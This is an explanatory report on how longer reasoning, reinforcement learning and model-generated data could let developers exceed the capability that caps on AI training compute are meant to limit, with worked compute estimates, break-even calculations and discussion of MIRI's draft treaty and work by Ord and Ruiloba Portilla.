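# Reasoning time, reinforcement learning and model-generated data as ways round a limit on AI training compute

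## What a limit on a training run measures, and the compute outside it

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical values called parameters. Developers start with random values and adjust them in small steps while the model processes a very large amount of text and other data. This process is called training, and training compute is the total amount of arithmetic it takes. Training compute has grown along with what models can do, and using a lot of it requires thousands of expensive chips. Several governments have therefore used it in laws to identify the most capable models, and some researchers have proposed capping it.

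A cap on training compute limits capability only to the extent that capability comes from training. Developers can also let a finished model reason for longer over each question, do large amounts of reinforcement learning after the main training run, or have many copies of a model write new training data. How much the cap still limits them depends on how much capability each use of compute adds, and on whether anyone can count and verify that compute.

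Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. For most models so far, this has been the longest stage. Post-training is any later training that changes the parameters. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training program changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout. Inference means running a model to produce output without changing its parameters. It happens whenever someone asks a chatbot a question, but developers also do a great deal of it to produce rollouts and synthetic data, which is training data written by a model.

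### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can do at most about 990 trillion FLOP/s when each number takes up 16 bits of memory, and roughly twice that at 8 bits. Analysts often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, so a data centre with 10,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, holds 20,000 H100-equivalents.

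The H100-equivalent suits training better than inference, because memory speed often limits a chip that is generating text. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series from a research organisation that compiles statistics on AI, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for its computing capacity in FLOP/s.

If you know the chips, you can work out the total:

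compute in FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or recover from faults. Utilisation is the term whose value outsiders know least well. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% for pretraining and 5 to 20% for RL, though their appendix gives 1 to 10% for RL. Cloud companies sell compute by the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. At 25% utilisation an H100 performs about 9 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours. That costs $1.7 million to $3.4 million at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume.

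When the chips can't be observed, compute can also be estimated from the model itself. A model with N active parameters uses about 2N FLOP to generate a token and about 6N to train on one. Generating a token takes one forward pass through the network, which uses each active parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would have altered the model's error and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. The rule counts only active parameters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters on a given token. It leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text, so it is less accurate for very long inputs.

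For example, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a 2022 language model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. With the same compute, the trained model could generate about 4 trillion tokens.

Generating a token takes a third as many FLOP as training on one, but it can take nearly as much chip time. Suppose pretraining runs at 25% utilisation and generation at 10%, which is plausible given Denain and Wu's ranges. Training on a token then takes chip time in proportion to 6N/0.25 = 24N, and generating one takes 2N/0.10 = 20N. A limit written in FLOP therefore gives generation less weight than its share of chip time, and reasoning, rollouts and synthetic data are all mostly generation.

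### Why regulators settled on training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and the developer then takes on extra duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the advantages of this measure. A developer can estimate training compute before a model exists, but can test the model only once it does. Third parties, such as the company that rents out the chips, may be able to check the figure without seeing trade secrets. The duties fall on the developers with the most money. Training compute has also tracked capability, though imperfectly.

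The evidence that compute tracks capability, and so that a number of FLOP could stand in for a level of capability, comes from scaling laws. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that prediction error fell smoothly as compute rose, in proportion to compute raised to a power of about −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cut the error by about 11%. The curve held over many factors of ten, and models with lower prediction error also tended to do better on tasks that nobody had trained them to do. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, found that a developer with a fixed amount of compute does best to increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter.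 By the 6N rule, 10^24 FLOP is then enough to train a model of about 90 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens of text.

Training compute is a weaker proxy for capability than it used to be. Developers' methods improve, and on historical trends the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by about a factor of three each year. A capability that takes 10^24 FLOP to reach today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years. Erben and colleagues also report that pretraining compute correlates less strongly with capability than before. They attribute this to models that reason at length before answering, to synthetic data, and to training methods that rely heavily on inference. They still recommend the measure for the narrower purpose of identifying the ten or twenty most advanced models at any time.

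### Limits on the run, the cluster and the stock

A limit can apply to different parts of the hardware formula. A per-run cap limits the total FLOP used to train one model. A cluster limit restricts how many chips anyone may link together, with or without monitoring, and so limits how fast a run can accumulate FLOP. A chip-stock ceiling limits the total computing capacity a country or company may hold, however it uses the chips.

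The most detailed example comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In November 2025 the team published a draft treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team sees no political will for such an agreement yet and calls its own numbers best guesses.

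The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. Between 10^22 FLOP and these caps, a developer needs approval, is monitored, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues call all three numbers thresholds, but in ordinary regulatory usage the two upper limits are caps and only 10^22 FLOP is a threshold, because crossing it triggers duties.

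The caps are low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so the draft would forbid training either model again. Scher and colleagues chose low numbers because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model.

The cluster rule backs up the caps by requiring any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity to sit in a monitored facility. Chips count as a group if they share a site, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on one job. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would exceed the threshold by accident, but three standard eight-chip servers in one building would be enough to exceed it.

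The table shows how well the cluster rule protects the caps by comparing two clusters. The faster one, sixteen H100s working in 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, performs 16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP each second. The draft counts 8-bit operations at face value, so the cluster's total under the treaty grows at the same rate. The slower one runs at 16 bits and 25% utilisation, which is closer to what Denain and Wu assume for real pretraining.

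| Total | What the draft attaches to it | 8-bit, 50% utilisation | 16-bit, 25% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring above this | 7.3 days | 29 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Cap on post-training | 73 days | 9.6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | Cap on any training run | 2 years | 8 years |

An unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size can therefore exceed the monitoring threshold in about a week. It would need at least two years to reach the main cap, which most people would consider protection. It could reach the post-training cap in ten weeks, and ten weeks on half a million dollars' worth of hardware does not look like much of an obstacle. Further training of an existing model is also what would be most useful to a small, patient violator.

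The draft would let the overall stock of chips remain in existence, mainly so that people could keep using today's models. The parties would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how chips are used. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that decided to break the agreement could therefore move quickly, whereas without chips it might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure.

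Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. At 990 trillion FLOP/s per H100-equivalent and 35% utilisation, that fleet would perform 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour. No single job would use the whole fleet, but the comparison shows how far existing capacity exceeds a cap on individual runs. Epoch AI more tentatively estimates the world's total at around 20 million H100-equivalents.

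### Where developers' compute goes

Only a small part of that capacity is used for the training runs that a per-run cap mainly targets. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and that 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts OpenAI's inference spending in the same year at $1.8 billion. By these estimates, final runs accounted for about 7% of OpenAI's combined spending on R&D compute and inference.

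OpenAI might have been unusual, so Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for two much smaller Chinese developers that had published accounts to list their shares in Hong Kong. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends on a rough estimate for one video model, and is about 12% without that model. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending.

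A regulator who tracks only final training runs can also miss growth in the total compute used to develop models. OpenAI used less compute in the final run for GPT-5 than in the one for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

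Serving users takes a large and changing share of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after R&D had taken more in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives newer estimates for Anthropic, based on the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing. Of $8.95 billion in compute costs in the first half of 2026, serving paying customers took at most 27%, and training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models took at least 66%. A year earlier, customers had accounted for up to 44%. These shares are uncertain because Anthropic does not disclose how it allocates the chips shared across its work. The 66% also includes a good deal of inference, since it counts the staff's use of Claude.

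Company accounts are a poor substitute for such estimates because research budgets pay for much besides chips. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on R&D in 2025 against a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, a ratio of about five to two. Epoch AI's estimate of the ratio for compute is close to one to one.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a theoretical reason to expect developers to spend heavily on both. A developer can often reach the same performance with more training and less inference, or the reverse. If ten times more training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of ten, the cheapest plan spends about the same on each. If only about three times more training compute is needed for that saving, the cheapest plan spends twice as much on training as on inference. A cap on training pushes the developer away from the cheapest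 plan, but the developer can still use more inference to make up for less training. In the first case, a developer limited to a tenth of the training compute it wanted could recover the performance by spending ten times as much on inference, if it had the chips and the trade-off still held over that range.

Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which excludes running a finished model. They cite the recent move towards longer reasoning as one sign that their agreement may not be sufficient for long, and say that controls on inference would have to be more invasive than those they propose.

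Developers can use the compute that a cap pushes out of pretraining in three main ways. They can scale up reasoning time, with longer reasoning, more attempts or more agents on each question. They can do more reinforcement learning, which the draft's post-training cap covers, although most of the work in it may be generation. Or they can have models write synthetic data for a training run that itself stays under the limit. All three uses need chips, so if per-run caps fail to limit them, and cluster limits and inspections cannot compensate, a ceiling on the number of chips may be the only limit that still restrains developers.

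## Estimating how much training compute longer reasoning can replace

How far longer reasoning weakens a limit on training compute depends on three quantities. The first is how much more inference compute a model needs to answer equally well after training with a tenth of the compute. The second is how much training compute longer reasoning can replace before more reasoning stops helping. The third is how many questions the model can answer before the extra inference compute exceeds the training compute saved, since training happens once but reasoning is repeated for every question.

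### Ways to spend compute on an answer

The most familiar way is a longer chain of reasoning. The model writes out intermediate steps before its answer and reads them as it goes, which lets it split a problem into parts, catch a mistake and try something else.

Another way is to make many attempts at the same question and keep one of them. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

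chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro (2025) solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total.

Making many attempts at a problem helps only if something can pick out the correct one, such as a proof checker or automatic tests for a computer program. Without a checker, the developer can take the most common answer, which helps only when the model already gives the right answer more often than any other. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of 25 attempts is right about 85% of the time, but if it gets the question right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time.

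Search makes the selection earlier, among partial solutions. The program has the model extend many of them, scores them, drops the weak ones and spends its compute on the rest, much as a chess program does with sequences of moves. Developers also run parallel agents, which are copies of a model that take on different parts of a task or different approaches to it and exchange results. All of these methods are forms of reasoning-time scaling, which is also called inference scaling or test-time scaling. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, uses the last of these terms.

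Gains from these methods flatten for reasons that more chips don't fix. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 1% of the model's attempts are correct, about half of the accepted answers are correct, however many attempts the model makes. Even with a perfect checker, returns shrink. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of 10 lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before.

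Longer reasoning also can't supply a fact the model never learned. Jin, Wei and Brooks (2025) found in *The Energy Cost of Reasoning* that extra inference gave more accuracy per unit of energy than larger models did, with the notable gains on complex reasoning rather than factual recall.

### Early estimates of the exchange rate

An early measurement comes from Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing algorithm. AlphaZero pairs a neural network with a tree search that looks ahead from the current position, so Jones could vary training and search separately. He tested snapshots of models trained on the 9 × 9 board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player needed about 15 times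 less search compute to stay equally strong, until the search was down to a single position.

Jones was surprised at first that search could so easily replace training compute. His explanation was that search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve play across every position that might come up. For the same reason, the player has to search again at each move. Playing strength followed an S-curve as search grew, and more search can't improve a player that is already perfect.

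Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended the Hex experiments and looked at four other techniques, including repeated sampling and chains of reasoning. On most language tasks, they expected that a developer could save about one order of magnitude of training compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more compute on each answer. Where a task involves sequential reasoning or splits into easier parts, two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute might save about two of training compute. They expected larger savings, of three to four orders of magnitude for five to six more of inference, only where a computer can check solutions with little compute and failed attempts do little harm. They had seen that only in coding problems and formal mathematics.

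The techniques also interfere with each other when they work through the same mechanism, so Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that combining them would save two to three orders of magnitude of training compute. They predicted that companies would offer the public models tuned for cheap inference and keep much more capable, inference-heavy versions for internal use or a few customers.

Snell and colleagues (2024) found that a smaller model with extended reasoning can beat one 14 times larger on problems where the smaller model already has a fair chance. Later writers on governance repeated the figure, including Caparelli Piochi in *The Inference Gap*. The figure is a ratio of parameters. By the 6N rule, a model with 14 times the parameters takes 14 times the training compute if the developer trains it on the same data, and about 200 times if the data grows in proportion.

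OpenAI then built reasoning time into a product, o1. Its announcement in September 2024 included a chart showing that scores on a hard mathematics competition rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and, separately, with the compute used for each answer. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who has written an influential account of what this means for regulation, points out that OpenAI ran its next model, o3, on a set of visual puzzles with 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, and performance was still rising.

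From Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, drew a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 10^(1/0.7), or about 27, times as much inference to make up the difference. Ord warned against relying too much on such formulas, because the benefit of inference varies greatly between tasks.

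### A test against the proposed caps

Those estimates come from Hex programs and from models released before 2025. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) looks at more recent models with the caps in MIRI's draft treaty in mind. Ruiloba Portilla did the work on a fellowship with the team that wrote the draft, though MIRI does not necessarily share his views.

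He matched public test results from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and records how many tokens each one used, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main analysis covers four tests: graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics, a broad set of very hard academic questions, and reasoning over long documents. For each test, he sorted the runs into eight bands by number of tokens and into bands of training compute half an order of magnitude wide, then averaged the ten best scores in each combination of bands.

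In every half-year of releases he examined, scores rose with tokens and then levelled off. At any given number of tokens, models with more training compute scored higher, and he concludes that the best performance still takes a lot of both.

Ruiloba Portilla also measured how many tokens models trained with different amounts of compute needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. He calls this a gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but 1.6 million is 14.4 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. The stated gap happens to agree with Ord's rule of thumb, while the token counts agree better with the factor of 15 that Jones found in Hex.

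Both numbers are rough. Models in two bands whose lower edges are a factor of ten apart can differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.3 orders of magnitude of inference for each one of training. Most companies don't publish their training compute, so many of the inputs are also estimates. Each curve joins the best results from different models rather than following one model as it reasons for longer, and a group that used many tokens may contain newer models trained with better methods.

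The 70% threshold is also low by current standards. Experts with PhDs in the relevant field score 65%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, but Artificial Analysis has since measured GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, at 96.3%. A regulator can't use the comparison at 70% to judge whether a 10^24 model could reach 96% with any number of tokens. On the other hand, the analysis leaves out repeated sampling with a checker, which Ruiloba Portilla lists as future work and which gave Villalobos and Atkinson their largest savings.

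For a closer comparison, Ruiloba Portilla used two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Training the larger one took about nine times as much compute (4.9 × 10^24 FLOP against 5.5 × 10^23), but it uses only 5.1 billion parameters on each token, against 3.6 billion for the smaller, because both are mixtures of experts. Users can set either model to low or high reasoning effort. He compared the scores at those settings and calculated how much each model's score rose as it used more tokens.

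The larger model generally scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from extra tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents, the smaller model gained more. He calculated these gains per tenfold increase in tokens, so his phrase "per additional inference token" is slightly inaccurate. Each gain is calculated from two data points, so small differences between tests mean little.

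He draws conflicting conclusions from this comparison. In the summary he writes that larger models gain more from reasoning on harder tasks and smaller models gain more on easier ones. In the closing discussion he writes that inference "substitutes for training compute most effectively on harder, longer-horizon tasks". His results support the summary. If the large model's lead on SciCode grows as both models reason for longer, the developer of the small model can't close the gap with more reasoning. Substitution works best on tasks where the smaller model is already fairly competent, which also fits the condition on Snell and colleagues' result.

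Evidence from much smaller models supports the same conclusion. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) analysed the Pythia family, eight open models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters. It found that the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts rises more steeply with pretraining compute when k is large, so models with more pretraining gained more from extra attempts.

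The estimates are easier to compare when each is put in terms of a tenfold saving in training compute:

| Source | Setting | Extra inference for ten times less training | How far the exchange goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | 15× | Down to a single-position search |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Most language tasks | 10× to 100× | About a tenfold saving |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Cheaply checked answers | About 20× to 100× | A saving of 1,000× to 10,000× |
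| Ord | Rule of thumb | 27× | Until the technique plateaus |
| Ruiloba Portilla | GPQA Diamond at 70% | 14× in tokens | Until scores level off |

### When the saving on training runs out

The figure for GPQA Diamond is a number of tokens, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. If both models follow the Chinchilla rule, the 10^24 FLOP model has about 91 billion parameters and the 10^25 FLOP model about 290 billion, so the smaller model uses about 3.2 times fewer FLOP per token. Generating fourteen times more tokens therefore takes about 4.5 times more FLOP per answer. This is below the tenfold minimum that Villalobos and Atkinson gave for language tasks, so long reasoning seems to need less compute to replace training than Ruiloba Portilla's comparison with their estimate suggests.

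Calculating the break-even point requires knowing whether the token counts cover one question or the whole evaluation. On an archived page for another of its tests, Artificial Analysis defines token usage as the total for the whole evaluation. The counts for GPQA Diamond fit that definition. The test has 198 questions, so 111,300 tokens is about 560 per question and 1.6 million is about 8,100, both ordinary lengths for a model that explains its answer. If the model used 1.6 million tokens on a single question, its output would be about as long as a dozen novels.

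Using 2N FLOP per generated token, one pass through the test costs the larger model

111,300 × 2 × (2.89 × 10^11) ≈ 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP

and costs the smaller model

1,600,000 × 2 × (9.1 × 10^10) ≈ 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP

The difference is about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP per pass, or 1.15 × 10^15 per question. The developer saved 9 × 10^24 FLOP on training, so the difference would add up to that saving after about 8 billion questions.

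The number of passes through the questions that the token counts cover is less certain. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a repeat count for each test, and Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond*, which borrows part of Artificial Analysis's scoring method, samples every question five times. If the token counts cover five passes, the break-even point moves to about 39 billion questions. But the larger model would then have used only about 110 tokens per answer, which is very short for a graduate-level science problem, so a single pass seems more likely.

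Other assumptions matter as much:

| Assumption | Break-even, in questions |
|---|---|
| One pass, Chinchilla-sized models, counted in FLOP | 8 billion |
| The same, with the gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude that Ruiloba Portilla states | 4 billion |
| The same as the first row, counted in chip time (25% utilisation for training, 10% for generation) | 3 billion |
| Five passes | 39 billion |
| Active parameters of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 170 billion |

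The last row is probably the most relevant to current models. Developers now build models with far fewer active parameters than the Chinchilla rule suggests and train them on more text, because each answer then takes less compute. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models have been shrinking relative to the Chinchilla size by about half every 15 months. Because the smaller model uses so few active parameters per token, its long reasoning takes little compute, and its developer can answer many more questions before the larger training run would have been the better choice.

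Whether longer reasoning saves compute overall depends on how many questions the model answers. A consumer service with 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day would pass 8 billion questions in eight days, and after that the extra reasoning would use more compute than the smaller training run saved. For a developer with a million important questions, the extra reasoning would take about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of a 10^24 FLOP training run. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, that would cost $5,000 to $10,000, compared with $15 million to $30 million for the training it replaced. So a developer with a moderate number of questions can get round the cap for very little money, as long as the smaller model can reach the required level at all.

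### What larger budgets buy at the frontier

Adding compute for each question has had mixed results on much harder problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested whether models could prove or disprove 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify them. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who curates the main catalogue of Erdős problems, chose conjectures that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

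GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The two solutions cost $218 and $247.

OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices when the runs took place, and they were about twice the prices used in the test software. The attempts that used up their budget had therefore cost between $545 and $572. In the same run Astra disproved a third conjecture, problem 1 in Bloom's catalogue, for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count this solution in the score because it went over budget. Nearly doubling the budget thus raised the number of solutions from two to three.

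Adamczewski and Bloom also ran Astra on the same problems with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. They describe these runs as less systematic than the benchmark, and Epoch AI warns readers in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) not to treat them as a score. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures for more than $220,000 in compute, compared with two for about $20,000 in the benchmark run.

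The results for individual problems show why. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, so the later attempts did not raise the number of problems solved. It solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, for $405 and $1,384, and two other problems in one of three attempts each. A single attempt at any of these three could easily have failed, so repetition helped. Astra also made 172 completed attempts on 56 conjectures that it never solved. If its average chance of success on those had been as high as 2% per attempt, 172 straight failures would have happened only about 3% of the time.

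Part of the cost comes from writing the proof in Lean, which can be harder than finding it. An OpenAI model settled an earlier Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. So a model may find a correct argument and still fail the test. The results also can't isolate the effect of training compute. Astra's post-training, design and probably much else differ from those of the four models that solved nothing, and nobody gave those four a larger budget.

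Others have since solved more of these conjectures. As of October 29, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them through an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The 172 failures were therefore evidence about the model and set-up tested, but a poor guide to what the next system could do.

Companies' own announcements are less useful for estimating an exchange rate, since they tend to omit failures. In August, OpenAI said that an internal version of Astra had produced ten new mathematical results for less than $2,000 each. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

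### Ord's case against training thresholds

In his 2025 essay, Ord considers a developer that trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, well below any legal threshold, and then runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference. By his rule of thumb, this adds the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Ord wrote that this "threatens to break this entire approach of training-compute thresholds". He added that the developer could reserve the extra inference for a few important tasks, using 100,000 times the usual compute to perform them at the level of a new generation of model.

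He also explained why regulators would find it hard to fix the threshold by also counting inference compute. A training threshold sorts models into those that could be dangerous and those that could not. If inference counts too, the same model can fall above or below the threshold depending on how long someone lets it reason, so regulators would have to govern uses as well as models.

Ord's example, in which four orders of magnitude more inference replace three orders of magnitude of training compute, may overstate how much training longer reasoning can replace. Villalobos and Atkinson found savings of that size only where answers are easy to check, and those savings took five or six orders of magnitude more inference. According to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*, the trade-off between training and inference works only within a limited span, often a few orders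 of magnitude. Ord himself calls plateaus the main limitation, and he doubted that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times more inference.

However, Ruiloba Portilla found that on most of his tests, the number of tokens at which scores peaked grew over time, while the rate at which scores rose with tokens showed no consistent trend. Developers have learned to make reasoning useful for longer, and a cap on training compute would not stop them from learning more.

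A further objection is that the gains from longer reasoning are uneven across tasks. Ord agrees, and expects the largest gains on tasks where solutions can be verified objectively and would take people a long time to find. This gives a regulator limited reassurance, because breaking into a computer system is such a task. An attacker can tell whether an attempt worked and can often try again.

The high cost of each use is a better reason for calm, at least at first. Ord notes that if a developer reaches a given capability by using 100 times more inference instead of more training, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined a system that does human-level work for $10,000 an hour, when it might have cost a dollar, because its abilities come from inference. Few people could afford it, and researchers and governments could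 study it before it spread. He also recalled that the preview version of o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old child could do in a couple of minutes.

The cost of inference restrains a service with millions of users far more than it restrains a developer using a model for its own research, or someone who wants help with a single weapon. Ord (2025) makes this point about stolen models in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the later version of his argument. A thief who needs good answers to only a few questions can pay for the inference, so more models are good enough to be worth stealing.

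The inference cost may also be temporary. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, accepts that inference is often the more efficient way to improve on tasks a model can solve at all, but argues that the price of reaching any given capability falls quickly. Epoch AI has estimated that the price falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year depending on the test, with a median of 50. For running Artificial Analysis's combined index, Ruiloba Portilla's median is a factor of 73 a year, though his estimate ranges from 27 to 32,000 depending on how he weights the data and whether he includes one outlying group. If the price fell by a factor of 50 a year, Ord's $10,000 hour would cost $4 after two years. Under a worldwide cap on training, the price would probably fall more slowly, because some of the past decline came from newer models trained with more compute.

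By October 2025 Ord had softened his conclusion. He wrote that long reasoning "complicates" thresholds but that regulators need not abandon them, because models with a lot of training compute also benefit from inference and will probably remain the most capable. Ruiloba Portilla's data support this. But the argument works better for thresholds than for caps, because a threshold only has to pick out the leading models. A cap fails if a 10^24 model with long reasoning exceeds the level of ability the cap was meant to prevent, even if a 10^25 model would have been more capable.

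Ord also worries that developers will use long reasoning to produce training data for the next model. This needs separate treatment because the compute used for that reasoning affects the next model's parameters.

Caparelli Piochi's paper, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, takes a stronger position than Ord's later work. The abstract describes a "threshold decoupling gap", in which a developer reaches frontier capability without extra scrutiny by combining a training run below the threshold with heavy inference. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which stayed under the European threshold and matched the reported performance of o1. But both are reasoning models, and OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so we can't tell from their equal scores how much training the reasoning replaced. It is equally possible that DeepSeek trained more efficiently.

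Caparelli Piochi also argues that the problem grows when developers use models as agents, since one task may involve hundreds of calls to the model, and total inference can far exceed training compute. That is true over a model's lifetime but not for a single task. For the 91-billion-parameter model above, 500 calls that each generate 100,000 tokens take about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of its training compute. A regulator would therefore have trouble detecting an individual agent by its compute use.

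His point about testing is stronger. Safety evaluators usually test a model before release at a fixed reasoning budget, but a customer may later run it with a much larger one. He proposes that developers declare the largest budget they allow and that evaluators test dangerous capabilities at that budget. The Erdős runs show how much the choice of budget can matter. An evaluator who stopped Astra at $300 would have recorded problem 1, a conjecture from 1931, as beyond its ability, but Astra disproved it for $405.

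## Counting the compute in reinforcement learning and judging what it buys

Long reasoning helps only a model that has learned to use it, and developers teach that mainly through reinforcement learning (RL). A large part of the work in RL is generating text, which looks much like ordinary use of a model. Published estimates of how much RL compute improves a model differ widely.

### One step of the loop

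Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) survey 86 works in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. They describe RL as a repeated cycle of picking a batch of tasks, generating several rollouts for each, scoring them, updating the parameters, and sending the new parameters to the machines that generate the next batch.

Picking tasks takes almost no compute. Generating a rollout takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of active parameters. An agent's rollout also contains text the model did not write, such as the output of a program it ran, and reading that text also takes about 2N FLOP per token.

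The compute needed for scoring varies widely. A program that compares an answer with the known one, or runs a set of software tests, uses almost no AI chip time. A reward model, which reads the rollout once and outputs a score, takes about 2 FLOP per token for each of its active parameters. A language model that reasons before grading also generates tokens, and can use far more compute.

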